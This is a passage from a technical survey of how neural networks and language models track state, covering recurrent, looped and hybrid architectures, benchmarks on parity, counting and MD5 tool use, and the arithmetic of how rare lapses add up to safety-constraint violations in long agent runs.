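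Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, compared many such designs. The networks trained on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and faced strings of 40 to 256 in the test, with five seeds each:

| Network | Parity | Circle of five places |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 54.5 ± 1.5% | 50.7 ± 7.8% |
| DeltaNet, standard | 58.4 ± 1.1% | 49.0 ± 5.4% |
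| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 97.2 ± 1.7% | 47.3 ± 6.0% |
| Diagonal with complex factors | 61.8 ± 6.8% | 90.4 ± 4.3% |
| PD-SSM | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.5 ± 0.7% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |

Negative eigenvalues did not help with the circle, because repeated multiplication by −1 returns to the start after two steps and the circle needs a cycle of five. A complex factor can produce a five-step cycle by rotating the state 72 degrees at each move.

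The diagonal network with complex factors could also represent parity, since −1 is a rotation of 180 degrees, but it did not learn to.

Terzić and colleagues propose PD-SSM, which uses a matrix with exactly one nonzero entry in each column. This matrix can act as a transition table because each state has its own entry in the hidden state, and an event moves the value from one entry to another. The matrix's nonzero entries have magnitudes slightly below 1, so the value shrinks over time. This matters less than it would for a stored sign, because the current state's entry remains the largest. PD-SSM also generalized on several sets of reorderings of five objects, but it scored about 1% with 32 different reorderings as inputs.

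### How rounding can replace a negative eigenvalue

In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, a Gated DeltaNet gets around Grazzi and colleagues' proof by computing with numbers rounded to multiples of 1/25.

A small example shows how rounding can keep track of parity. The hidden state consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, in units of 1/25. At each press the network computes

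$$x' = \tfrac{16}{25}x - \tfrac{12}{25}y - 1.2, \qquad y' = -\tfrac{12}{25}x + \tfrac{9}{25}y - 1.6$$

This is a DeltaNet update with $\beta = 1$ and $k = (0.6, 0.8)$, and its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. The result depends on whether the network rounds each term to a whole unit before adding:

| | Exact arithmetic | Each term rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| After 1 press | (1.52, −3.64) | (1, −4) |
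| After 2 presses | (1.52, −3.64) | (2, −3) |
| After 3 presses | (1.52, −3.64) | (1, −4) |

With exact arithmetic, the state settles after one press, but with rounding it alternates forever, and this alternation encodes the parity. Setting $\beta$ to 0 for all other events leaves the state unchanged.

Networks with non-negative eigenvalues can track separate lock and unlock buttons without this trick. The same work proves that Gated DeltaNet can track every automaton that consists only of flip-flops.

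A solution that relies on rounding could break if the network is moved to hardware with a different number format. It also seems hard to learn from short strings. The standard Gated DeltaNet scored close to chance on parity in experiments by Pert and colleagues and by Terzić and colleagues, while the much larger Gated DeltaNet in StateBench succeeded at counting in a cycle.

### Exact and contracting updates

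Training rarely produces a factor of exactly −1. The table shows how much of the stored signal remains after many presses if the learned factor is slightly off:

| Learned factor | After 500 presses | After 5,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 0.66% | practically nothing |
| −0.999 | 61% | 0.67% |
| −0.9999 | 95% | 61% |

The sign is still right, but it becomes harder to detect. Suppose a later layer compares the signal with a threshold that should be 0 but is 0.01. With a factor of −0.99, the signal after 500 presses is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, so the layer gives the same answer whether the valve is locked or unlocked. A factor such as −1.01 instead makes the signal 145 times larger after 500 presses.

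A nonlinear update can repair such errors as it goes. For example, a classical recurrent network might replace $h$ with $\tanh(-3h)$ at each press, where tanh flattens out at −1 and 1. If the state has slipped to 0.9, the next two presses give −0.991 and 0.995, and the state then alternates between ±0.995. The weight doesn't have to be exact, and −4 would work as well as −3. A linear update can't repair errors this way because it scales the signal and any error in it by the same factor.

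Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, published a comparison of the two kinds of update in August 2026. They trained six small networks on strings of length 16 and tested them on lengths up to 64. Their version of Mamba allows factors between −1 and 1, but produces them with a tanh, which in exact arithmetic never quite reaches either end. They also tested a design of their own, the Complex State Propagator, which shrinks the old state, adds a rotated input and rescales the result to a fixed size. These are the results at length 64, with the range over five seeds in brackets:

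| Network | Parity | Count modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 100% (all 100%) | 100% (all 100%) |
| Complex recurrent | 99.5% (98.2–100%) | 100% (all 100%) |
| Complex State Propagator | 78.2% (71.6–100%) | 92.7% (82.6–99.7%) |
| Its parallel version | 75.6% (62.8–89.5%) | 68.4% (62.3–74.6%) |
| Mamba | 66.1% (59.5–69.6%) | 56.4% (54.9–57.1%) |
| Transformer | 60.6% (59.2–61.6%) | 48.4% (48.0–49.2%) |

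The lower scores are worse than they look, because Li and Lu averaged accuracy over every position in the string. A network that was perfect on the first 16 positions and guessed on the other 48 would score 62.5% on parity and 50% on counting modulo 3. Compared with those scores, the transformer learned nothing that carried over to the later positions, and Mamba learned very little. Mamba's failure shows that permitting negative factors doesn't ensure that training finds one close enough to −1.

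On parity at length 64, one of the Complex State Propagator's five seeds scored 100% and the other four scored between 71.6% and 73.7%, so the average of 78.2% doesn't represent any of them. All five had scored 100% at the training length, so testing at that length would not have identified the one that generalized.

The comparison tests only very small networks, on sequences only four times the training length. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, since the architectures differ in other ways. Still, size can't explain the ranking, because the simple recurrent network had 2,770 parameters and the transformer had 41,235.

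### Looped transformers

A looped transformer is also recurrent because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole input. Longer problems can therefore get more passes without more parameters. Each recurrent step processes the whole input, whereas each step of an LSTM processes one event.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* tests this on five objects, with 2 to 10 swaps in training and one pass per swap. The scores are the share of examples in which the model placed all five objects correctly, averaged over three seeds:

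| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 38.1% | 0.0% | near 0% |
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Looped, 4 wider layers | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |

Looping helps. The best looped model did about as well on 20 to 40 swaps as the ordinary model did on 11 to 19. But on the longest problems it placed only 22% of individual objects correctly, and guessing would get 20% right.

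The decline is too steep to come from isolated, independent mistakes. The problems in the second column are on average twice as long as those in the first, so a constant error rate per swap would lower the best model's accuracy from 99.4% to about 98.8%. It fell to 35.1%, which means the learned update stops working properly at greater lengths.

The input format also had a strong effect. The figures above come from models that received each swap as a single symbol, with no position encoding. Adding a standard position encoding cut the one-layer model's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18%. When the swaps came as short sentences, the model needed the position encoding to learn the task, and even with it scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. Plant logs look more like these sentences than like single symbols. Extra passes at test time helped a little on 20 to 40 swaps, but accuracy on the longest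 problems stayed low in every setting.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, got much further with two changes to training. They looped the middle layers of a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained it on up to 32 moves. First, they gave each pass its own target, so pass 10 has to produce the state after the tenth move. Second, they rescaled the hidden state after every pass to the size it had after the first. Without this rescaling, a state that grew by 1% per pass would be 163 times as large after 512 passes.

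At 512 moves, 16 times the training length, the model got all five objects right in 95.5% of tests, with a standard deviation of 11 points over six seeds. In separate tests, models trained with the same recipe on up to 16 moves stayed accurate up to 256. Without the rescaling, they stayed accurate only up to about twice the training length. With the rescaling but training only on the final answer, accuracy at 256 moves was between 19% and 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. Controlling the size of the state is therefore necessary in this set-up, but it doesn't by itself make the update correct.

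Engineers can easily supply the targets for each pass when the state is a permission bit, because they can compute the bit after every event in a training log. Reliability is harder to get. For every larger version of the same model, the best of three seeds was perfect at 256 moves, but average accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 80.7%, with standard deviations of 33 to 43 points. A looped model also has to stop at the right moment. At the longest lengths, running a few passes beyond the one that gave the right answer brought accuracy close to zero. Wang and colleagues trained the model to signal when it had finished, which came close to stopping it after exactly one pass per move.

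### Adding attention to a recurrent network

An agent may need to know whether the valve is locked and also to look up the note that an operator left when locking it. Recurrence suits the first task and attention the second, so a hybrid of the two seems a natural choice. Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, tested this with lists of keys and values. The network had to give the sum of the values modulo 10, which requires tracking a state, and recall the value that belonged to a given key. Training used up to 25 pairs. The table shows networks that they trained on each task separately:

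| Network | Sum, 25 pairs | Sum, 40 pairs | Recall, 25 pairs | Recall, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 83% | 28% |
| Transformer | 98% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Attention on top of an LSTM | 100% | 10% | 100% | 89% |
| LSTM on top of attention | 100% | 10% | 100% | 76% |

The hybrids kept the transformer's recall but lost the LSTM's ability to keep a sum. The third row is surprising because the attention layers could have passed on the LSTM's state. Phan and colleagues attribute the loss to a shortcut in which attention learns to compute the sum directly from the inputs at training lengths. Once the training error is near zero, training no longer pushes the recurrent part to learn a rule that holds at longer lengths.

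Their remedy, delayed attention training, starts with the attention layers switched off. The LSTM trains alone for 1,500 rounds and learns to track the sum, so a working state is already available when the attention layers are switched on. Hybrids trained this way answered both questions correctly in more than 90% of cases at three times the training length. Accuracy dropped at 100 pairs, which the team attributes to attention dilution.

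Attention doesn't always do this damage, since hybrids in StateBench did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone. Its effect also depends on what it attends to and in which layer. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, studied a three-layer network that stores its state as angles and adds a change of angle at each event. In the baseline, attention reaches back only five positions. They then let one layer attend over 40 positions, either to representations that include the stored state or to the proposed changes, which they call memory writes. Attention to the writes could alter each change by at most 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees).

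The task was to keep a running sum modulo 5, with training on lengths 1 to 40. The table gives accuracy at length 80, where guessing scores 20%:

| What the long-range attention reads | In the last layer, 7 seeds | In the first layer, 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 69.2 ± 22.4% | 71.1 ± 23.3% |
| Stored state | 74.8 ± 6.2% | 19.4 ± 0.5% |
| Memory writes | 70.8 ± 8.3% | 62.6 ± 12.9% |

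In the last layer, attention to memory writes left the average almost unchanged but greatly reduced the spread across runs. Much of that reduction came from the two weakest baseline runs, which improved while several of the better ones got worse. Attention to the stored state gave a slightly better average and a slightly smaller spread, so the benefit isn't specific to memory writes. Attention to memory writes did better in the first layer, where the network performed no better than chance with attention to the stored state.

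Switching the correction off after training hardly changed the last-layer result, which suggests that the correction had helped the network learn but was no longer needed. Switching it off in the first layer reduced accuracy to 22.6%.

The baseline averaged 98.8% at length 40, but its seven runs ranged from 33% to 87% at length 80. An engineer would therefore have to test each trained network at the lengths the plant produces, because neither the architecture nor the score at the training length shows how well a particular run will handle longer sequences. At length 160, the last-layer networks and the baseline all averaged between 29% and 34%.

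## Do today's language models still lose track of state?

The networks in the experiments so far were mostly small, and researchers trained them on one task at a time. Commercial language models still lose track of state, even though they are far larger, learn from all kinds of text, and in many cases reason in writing before they answer. In tests from the autumn of 2026, leading models followed separate lock and unlock events well through long inputs, but they did no better than guessing on toggle-like tasks once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

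### Lock buttons and toggles in StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also reports StateBench results for six models that were not trained on its problems. Two are open models with 7 billion parameters: Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo 3 Hybrid, which adds Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. These two chose the final state from five options, so guessing would score 20%. The other four are commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final state.

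| Level | In the plant | 7B open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | An alarm that stays on | good | strong |
| Aperiodic | Lock and unlock buttons | about 90%, lower on long inputs | strong |
| Soluble | A toggle button | not reliable | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| General finite | Valves that swap permissions | at chance at every length | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

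The hybrid failed on swaps, although much smaller networks with the same kind of layer learned them perfectly at the training lengths when trained on StateBench itself. So an architecture that can track a state doesn't necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text.

Accuracy also depends on how a problem is worded. Each problem comes in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms, and the scores for the open models come from each model's best format. Some small models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems that imitated the RULER tests but close to guessing when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. A model's test result on one style of log therefore may not hold for another.

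For the commercial models, 10,000 to 64,000 tokens correspond to between a few hundred and a few thousand assignments. The benchmark's description calls them reasoning models but doesn't specify the reasoning setting or whether they could run code. The omission about code is serious because a model with a code tool could solve any of these problems with a short program. "Strong" results on the two easier levels don't rule out lapses, which need far larger tests to detect.

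Other tests give conflicting results on how far long reasoning reaches. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) gave ten models documents with 1,000 room swaps, a task from the hardest level. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. So at least some models can track a difficult state through 1,000 events, but five documents are too few to show that they do it reliably. A model that solves 55% of such documents would solve all five about one time in twenty.

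*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports much worse results. It tests twelve models on tasks such as permutation puzzles and following variables through Python code, and puts the horizon at 31 steps for o3-mini, 29 for o3 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are older models, and the specialized reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their figures are lower bounds. The gap between 30 steps and 1,000 is still too wide to give a single limit for language models.

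### Losing count of identical items

A still simpler task produces both kinds of error in nearly every model. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests whether models can count identical letters in a row separated by commas. The row starts with one letter and grows by one at a time, and the model is asked for the count once at each length, with all tools switched off. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

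They tested 205 models in 296 measurements, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning. Every model whose limit they could establish lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Accuracy typically collapsed from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity.

The first wrong answer usually came before the collapse. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model made a mistake and then gave exact answers again at greater lengths. These isolated mistakes resemble sporadic state-tracking errors, and the later collapse resembles a failure of length generalization, so a single scan can contain both. Some of the isolated mistakes may be due to chance, because 33 of the models have no setting to control the randomness of their answers.

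Newer models aren't reliably better. The median capacity was 35 items for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window (the longest input a model accepts) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Within one family it even fell:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
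| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |

Repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences in this table are not meaningful. The drop after Opus 4.6 is much larger than that. The choice of symbols also affects the count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs.

No finite automaton can count without an upper limit, but one with ten states can track a count's last digit by cycling through its states, one step per item. In one of their variations, Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, and seven of the configurations they tried followed the new answer formats closely enough to compare. In four of these, the capacity stayed between 0.81 and 1.03 times its value for the full number, so tracking only ten states was no easier in those four than keeping the full count.

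Gemini 3.7 Flash was an exception. When asked for the full number, it lost count at 367 items, and 32 of its 47 errors past that point were exactly 100 too low. It was right in 233 of 240 attempts at lengths up to 479 when asked for the last digit. If the items were toggle presses, an error of exactly 100 would leave the permission bit correct, because 100 is even. A model can therefore get the total wrong and still get the state that matters right, though an engineer could hardly rely on that.

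### Why writing out each state helps

A transformer that answers immediately has to combine all the events in a log within a fixed number of layers. If it writes down the state after each event, it can use those same layers again for every event. A toggle log might produce this scratchpad:

> 14:02 press, now unlocked. 14:07 press, now locked. 14:31 press, now unlocked.

To write each new scratchpad entry, a model reads the last state it wrote, finds the next event in the log, and applies that event to the state. None of these operations involves the whole history, which is why a scratchpad made parity so much easier for transformers to learn. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* cites a proof that, under standard conjectures, a transformer can recognize every regular language (any language a finite automaton can recognize) if the number of written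 steps grows in proportion to the input length.

The second job, finding the next event, is easy to overlook. In the example above, the model can use the times to keep its place. A row of identical letters has no such markers, so the model can't tell from a note such as "37 so far" which letter comes next.

This distinction fits what Dai and Fan found when they compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Raising the output limit for models that had reached it made little difference. On a second task, which required tracking four objects through a written series of swaps, reasoning lengthened the series that models could follow for 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. The same 13 models' counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

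| | Can the state be written down? | Can the model find its place again? | Median effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking four objects through swaps | yes | yes, each swap names its objects | 4.6 times as far |
| Counting identical letters | yes | no | none |

Other results support the explanation that the models lose their place. When Dai and Fan asked two models just to copy the row of letters, both failed at a length of a few hundred items. But three models could follow chains of references, streams of updates and a small automaton at lengths up to several times their counting capacity. In all three of these tasks, the value to remember has a name.

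Dai and Fan examined what reasoning does more directly, by altering the internal state of one open model, Gemma 4 26B. When it had to answer immediately, the model could no longer update the objects' positions once there were three or more swaps, though it still reported the last swap correctly. Dai and Fan then replaced its internal representation of the last swap with one from a different history, without changing the text. The model's answer moved toward the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% for a dummy replacement. With reasoning on, the model reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. Reasoning can therefore repair a faulty internal state if the log contains everything needed to rebuild it.

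This is a reason for the valve agent to log a time or serial number with every toggle press, since a log that only repeats "press" would be close to the worst case.

### Errors that breed errors

A scratchpad also exposes a transformer to a weakness of recurrent networks. If the model relies on its own notes instead of the whole log and writes "now unlocked" by mistake, later entries build on that mistake.

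Even a small error rate then limits how long a run can be. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the length at which a fraction $s$ of runs are still free of mistakes is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula to show how much a small gain in accuracy is worth:

| Accuracy per step | Length at which half of the runs still succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
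| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Real models did worse than the formula predicts. In the main experiment, the model was given a list of words, each with a number. On every turn it received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

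Accumulated mistakes can't explain this on their own. Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, counting it as right if the model added the next number correctly, even when the total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the run went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a model's earlier answers were either all correct or included a chosen share of wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of errors with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

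Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons: reinforcement learning had trained these models to answer correctly rather than to continue the text, and each turn began without the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason.

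Reasoning also let models handle longer tasks in a single turn. Several large models couldn't add more than six numbers without it, but with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at a pass mark of 80% correct. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step, the same as the hypothetical reader in the earlier examples. These models are from 2025, and the task is fairly easy because numbers can be added in any order, so a model can group them instead of carrying the total through every step.

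### Carrying four numbers through 196 calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used MD5, a task that allows no such grouping. MD5 turns a message into a 128-bit code called a digest. It keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 rounds, each depending on the one before. A single wrong bit along the way makes the final digest useless.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the basic version, software tools did the arithmetic exactly. The model had to call the tools in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next, and move each number to its new place after every round. A correct run takes 196 calls: two to start, three in each round and two to finish. Pai and Xian used messages whose digests the model was unlikely to have memorized.

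On the service that ran the model best, the logs contain 105 sessions:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Correct digest | 21 |
| Wrong digest | 13 |
| No digest | 71 |

The model was therefore right in 62% of the runs it finished, but most sessions did not finish. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished sessions stopped within the first 24 calls. Some of the 71 were runs that Pai and Xian abandoned during development, so the true success rate lies between 20% and 62%. Pai and Xian conclude that a language model can drive a long, exact procedure by itself, and the 21 correct runs prove that it can. For a valve, though, the 13 wrong digests are more worrying than the unfinished runs, because the model completed the procedure and returned a false result.

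Because the correct sequence is known, it is possible to identify exactly where each failure starts. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong places after a round. Other runs dropped or repeated calls. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. Random slips are unlikely to affect the same eight rounds in seven runs, so this looks more like a fault in how the model represents repetitive work.

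The most important factor was whether the model's earlier reasoning remained in its context. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and some services delete that channel between turns. When this happened, the same model with the same prompt and input usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the visible part of the conversation did not help. Perhaps the model had learned in training to use earlier reasoning only when it appeared in the separate channel.

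This is compatible with the Qwen3 results, where models did well without their old reasoning, because the visible answer to each turn of the running-total task was the state. Deleting the reasoning there lost nothing essential, whereas in the MD5 task the reasoning also contained the model's record of which number belonged where. An agent can probably discard old notes safely once the current state is written somewhere it will look.

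### When majority voting works

If a model makes occasional random errors, one can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two or more of three answers are wrong with probability

$$3e^2 - 2e^3$$

For $e = 1\%$, this is about 0.03%, so voting removes some 97% of the errors.

Majority voting helps much more when samples vote at every step than when they vote only on the final answer. A single run of 1,000 steps with 99.9% accuracy per step is entirely right 37% of the time. If three complete runs vote on the final answer, their wrong answers all differ and ties are broken at random, the chosen answer is right only about 45% of the time. If three samples vote at every step, and all three start each step from the state that won the last vote, the whole run is right about 99.7% of the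 time.

The experimental results match this arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the answers to long sums brought only marginal gains. Pai and Xian applied voting to single steps in a harder version of their task, where a second copy of gpt-oss-120b did the arithmetic in place of the exact tools. The typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$ when a sum grew too large, and a vote among three samples removed almost all such mistakes.

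The vote could not correct errors by the first copy, which carried the state, because that copy had only one vote. Even when Pai and Xian corrected every arithmetic result, runs still failed if this copy had misplaced a number. The vote protected only the arithmetic, even though state-carrying errors were more common than arithmetic errors in the failed runs.

Voting on the state as well would be an obvious next step, but it only works if the samples make different mistakes. Dai and Fan's repeated scans offer some hope, because at lengths near a model's capacity, five attempts agreed only about as often as independent draws would. The skipped rounds in the MD5 runs are less encouraging, because a vote can't correct an error that all three samples share, such as jumping from round 39 to round 48. A transformer whose attention settles on the wrong write in a particular log may also give the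 same wrong answer each time, so a clear majority could favor opening a locked valve.

### Where the first error falls

The MD5 experiment involved one model and a few dozen finished runs. Li, Song and colleagues published a much larger study of first errors, *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, in November 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to solve small planning puzzles by writing out a search. In each puzzle, the model starts with some resources and a set of rules for converting them, and has to reach a goal. For each combination of resources it finds, it must write whether the combination is new or already visited.

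A program replayed 24,000 of these written searches and located the first error in each of the 5,318 that had one. Of these first errors, 92% fell on steps where the model should have recorded a new or already visited combination. In 68%, the model had applied the right rule and only mixed up "new" and "visited". It made this mistake about 21 times in 10,000 such steps, but chose the wrong combination to explore next only about once in 10,000 opportunities.

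In terms of automata, this kind of state is easy to track because a combination, once visited, stays visited. The model had also written down everything it needed. Evidently, a scratchpad doesn't prevent lapses if the model still has to search it and can miss the relevant fact.

More training made the errors rarer but did not eliminate them. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, mix-ups fell from 184.5 per 10,000 steps to 0.66, or about one in 15,000 steps.

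Li and colleagues then took 767 searches that had gone wrong through such a mix-up and restarted each from just before the mistake. The result depends on how one scores it:

| | Whole search correct | Final plan valid |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 16.5% | 87.1% |
| One hint: "new" or "visited" | 44.5% | 87.7% |

The hint nearly tripled the share of flawless searches, so a single bit of state had been the main obstacle. But it hardly changed the share of valid plans, because a search with a faulty record can still reach the goal by another route. Checking only the final plans would have revealed little of the problem.

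To see whether the same holds for ordinary reasoning, Li and colleagues examined failed answers to difficult exam questions from GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in the written reasoning of two other models. The models were then given each faulty step again as a separate, short question. They failed at least two of four attempts in only 16% of cases, so most errors were slips in a long argument, on steps the models could usually get right in isolation.

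Correcting one error and letting the model continue raised the share of right final answers by 14.8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 1.6 points on the harder exam, where later steps often went wrong too. When only one error per answer was corrected, choosing the earliest worked best. It made 18.2% of the answers right, compared with 11.3% for an error chosen at random. These figures depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgment, which was sometimes wrong. In a separate check of one group of confirmed errors, only 6 of 11 proposed corrections were valid.

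### How far synthetic tasks bear on ordinary use

Tests such as counting commas or computing MD5 by hand are useful because the right answer is certain and the difficulty is easy to adjust, but both features also make them unlike most work people need from a language model. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient. They also report self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents, which involve household chores in a simulated home, questions that require research, and online shopping.

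Across 24 models, Dai and Fan found that counting capacity rises with the length of software task a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. The partial correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for general capability, and it remained significant after a correction for the 66 benchmarks they had screened. However, adding counting capacity to a prediction of METR's results produced an improvement that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dai and Fan say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Claude Opus 5 also counts far less well than Claude Opus 4, which is a reason not to treat counting capacity as a general measure of progress.

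A test closer to the agent's own situation gives worse results. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, asked seven leading models to predict how simulated software systems, such as a task manager or a fund's accounts, would respond to a command. The models received the current state and the program code for the command, so they didn't have to remember anything. The table gives the share of cases in which every field of the predicted state was right:

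| | Command changes nothing | Command changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 99–100% | 10–23% |
| Reasoning on | 99–100% | 19–25% |

In one case, a model replied that a task was already completed and changed nothing, although the state listed the task as "in progress". The models also often produced the right confirmation message along with a wrong state, so an agent that read only the message would miss the error. For four of the seven models, this happened in 50 to 64% of failures on commands that changed three or more fields.

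The score is low partly because some commands record the time at which they run, which no model can predict from the code, and because a prediction counts as wrong if any one of its twelve fields is wrong. In a larger set of examples, the models got 53 to 81% right when a single field changed but only 1 to 6% when five did. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often a model would misjudge a single permission bit. It does show that a fluent, correct-looking reply is poor evidence that the model has tracked the state correctly.

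The plant's log resembles the easier tasks because it records times and names its events, and because tracking the lock and unlock buttons requires only an aperiodic automaton, the kind that the newest models in StateBench handled well. An agent in a real plant could also run a few lines of code that read the log and return the permission. Dai and Fan switched such tools off, and Pai and Xian gave the model tools for arithmetic but none for storing the state. Their results therefore overstate the difficulty for an agent that uses a program to track state. Such an agent still has to call the program at the right moment and act on its output, and Sinha and colleagues point out that calling the right tools also takes reliable execution.

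## Why do rare lapses matter more for a safety constraint than for average reward?

If an agent misreads its permission once in 10,000 reads and earns one point per correct read, removing every lapse would raise its reward by only about 0.01%. But the agent breaks the rule about the valve if it opens the locked valve even once, and every further read adds to the chance of that.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is not just another reward term, partly because a violation can be rare but catastrophic. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how long the agent runs and what a single error causes.

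### How lapses add up

An episode is one complete run of the agent, such as a day at the plant. By the same reasoning as for accuracy per sequence, if each read goes wrong independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one lapse in $n$ reads is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000:

| Reads per episode | Average accuracy | Chance of at least one lapse | $np$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 1.0% | 1% |
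| 1,000 | 99.99% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 63% | 100% |

The last column is an upper limit that doesn't need independence. For two reads, the chance that at least one is wrong is the sum of the two separate chances minus the chance that both are wrong, so it can't exceed the sum. Adding further reads one at a time gives

$$\Pr[\text{at least one lapse}] \le np$$

This is Boole's inequality. It is close to the exact value when $np$ is small and says nothing once $np$ reaches 1.

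Going from 99.99% to 99.999% accuracy raises the average reward by only 0.009%, but it cuts the chance of a lapse in 1,000 reads from 9.5% to 1%.

### From a misreading to a violation

A lapse breaks the rule only if the agent reads "unlocked" while the valve is locked, and then actually opens it. The chance of this at any one read is

$$q = \Pr[\text{locked}] \times \Pr[\text{misread} \mid \text{locked}] \times \Pr[\text{opens} \mid \text{locked and misread}]$$

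where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that the valve is locked at 20% of reads, that the agent misreads both states equally often, and that it opens the valve half of the times it believes it may. Then $q$ is 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of a violation is about 1% in 1,000 reads and 9.5% in 10,000, so the extra conditions have bought a factor of ten in running time.

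Multiplying three averages can give the wrong value for this factor, because the conditions can be related. A valve may stay locked through a long, quiet night, and transformers make some of their errors when the last write is far back, so lapses may be more common while the valve is locked. If all the agent's lapses happened then, the overall lapse rate could still be 1 in 10,000, but $q$ would be five times as high, and the chance of a violation in 10,000 reads would be 39%. The agent may also be more likely to try opening the valve when it is locked. Operators might lock a valve because the pressure behind it is high, and that same pressure might be what leads the agent to try opening it. On the other hand, an agent that has nothing to do during maintenance will rarely try a locked valve.

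### When lapses come in clusters

Let $m$ be the average number of lapses in those episodes that contain at least one. Episodes without lapses add nothing to the total, so the expected number of lapses per episode, $np$, is the share of episodes with a lapse multiplied by $m$. Rearranging gives

$$\Pr[\text{at least one lapse}] = \frac{np}{m}$$

This is exact whether or not the lapses are independent. With 10,000 reads and independent lapses, $m$ is about 1.6, which gives the 63% in the table. If the same number of lapses came in bursts of 50, only 2% of episodes would contain a lapse. At 1,000 reads, independent lapses give 9.5% and the upper limit is 10%, so independence is close to the worst case for an episode of that length.

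For a fixed average accuracy, fewer runs violate the constraint when errors cluster, because only the first violation in a run matters. Errors cluster in language models whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, so estimating the number of failed runs from the average error rate, as if errors were independent, gives too high a figure.

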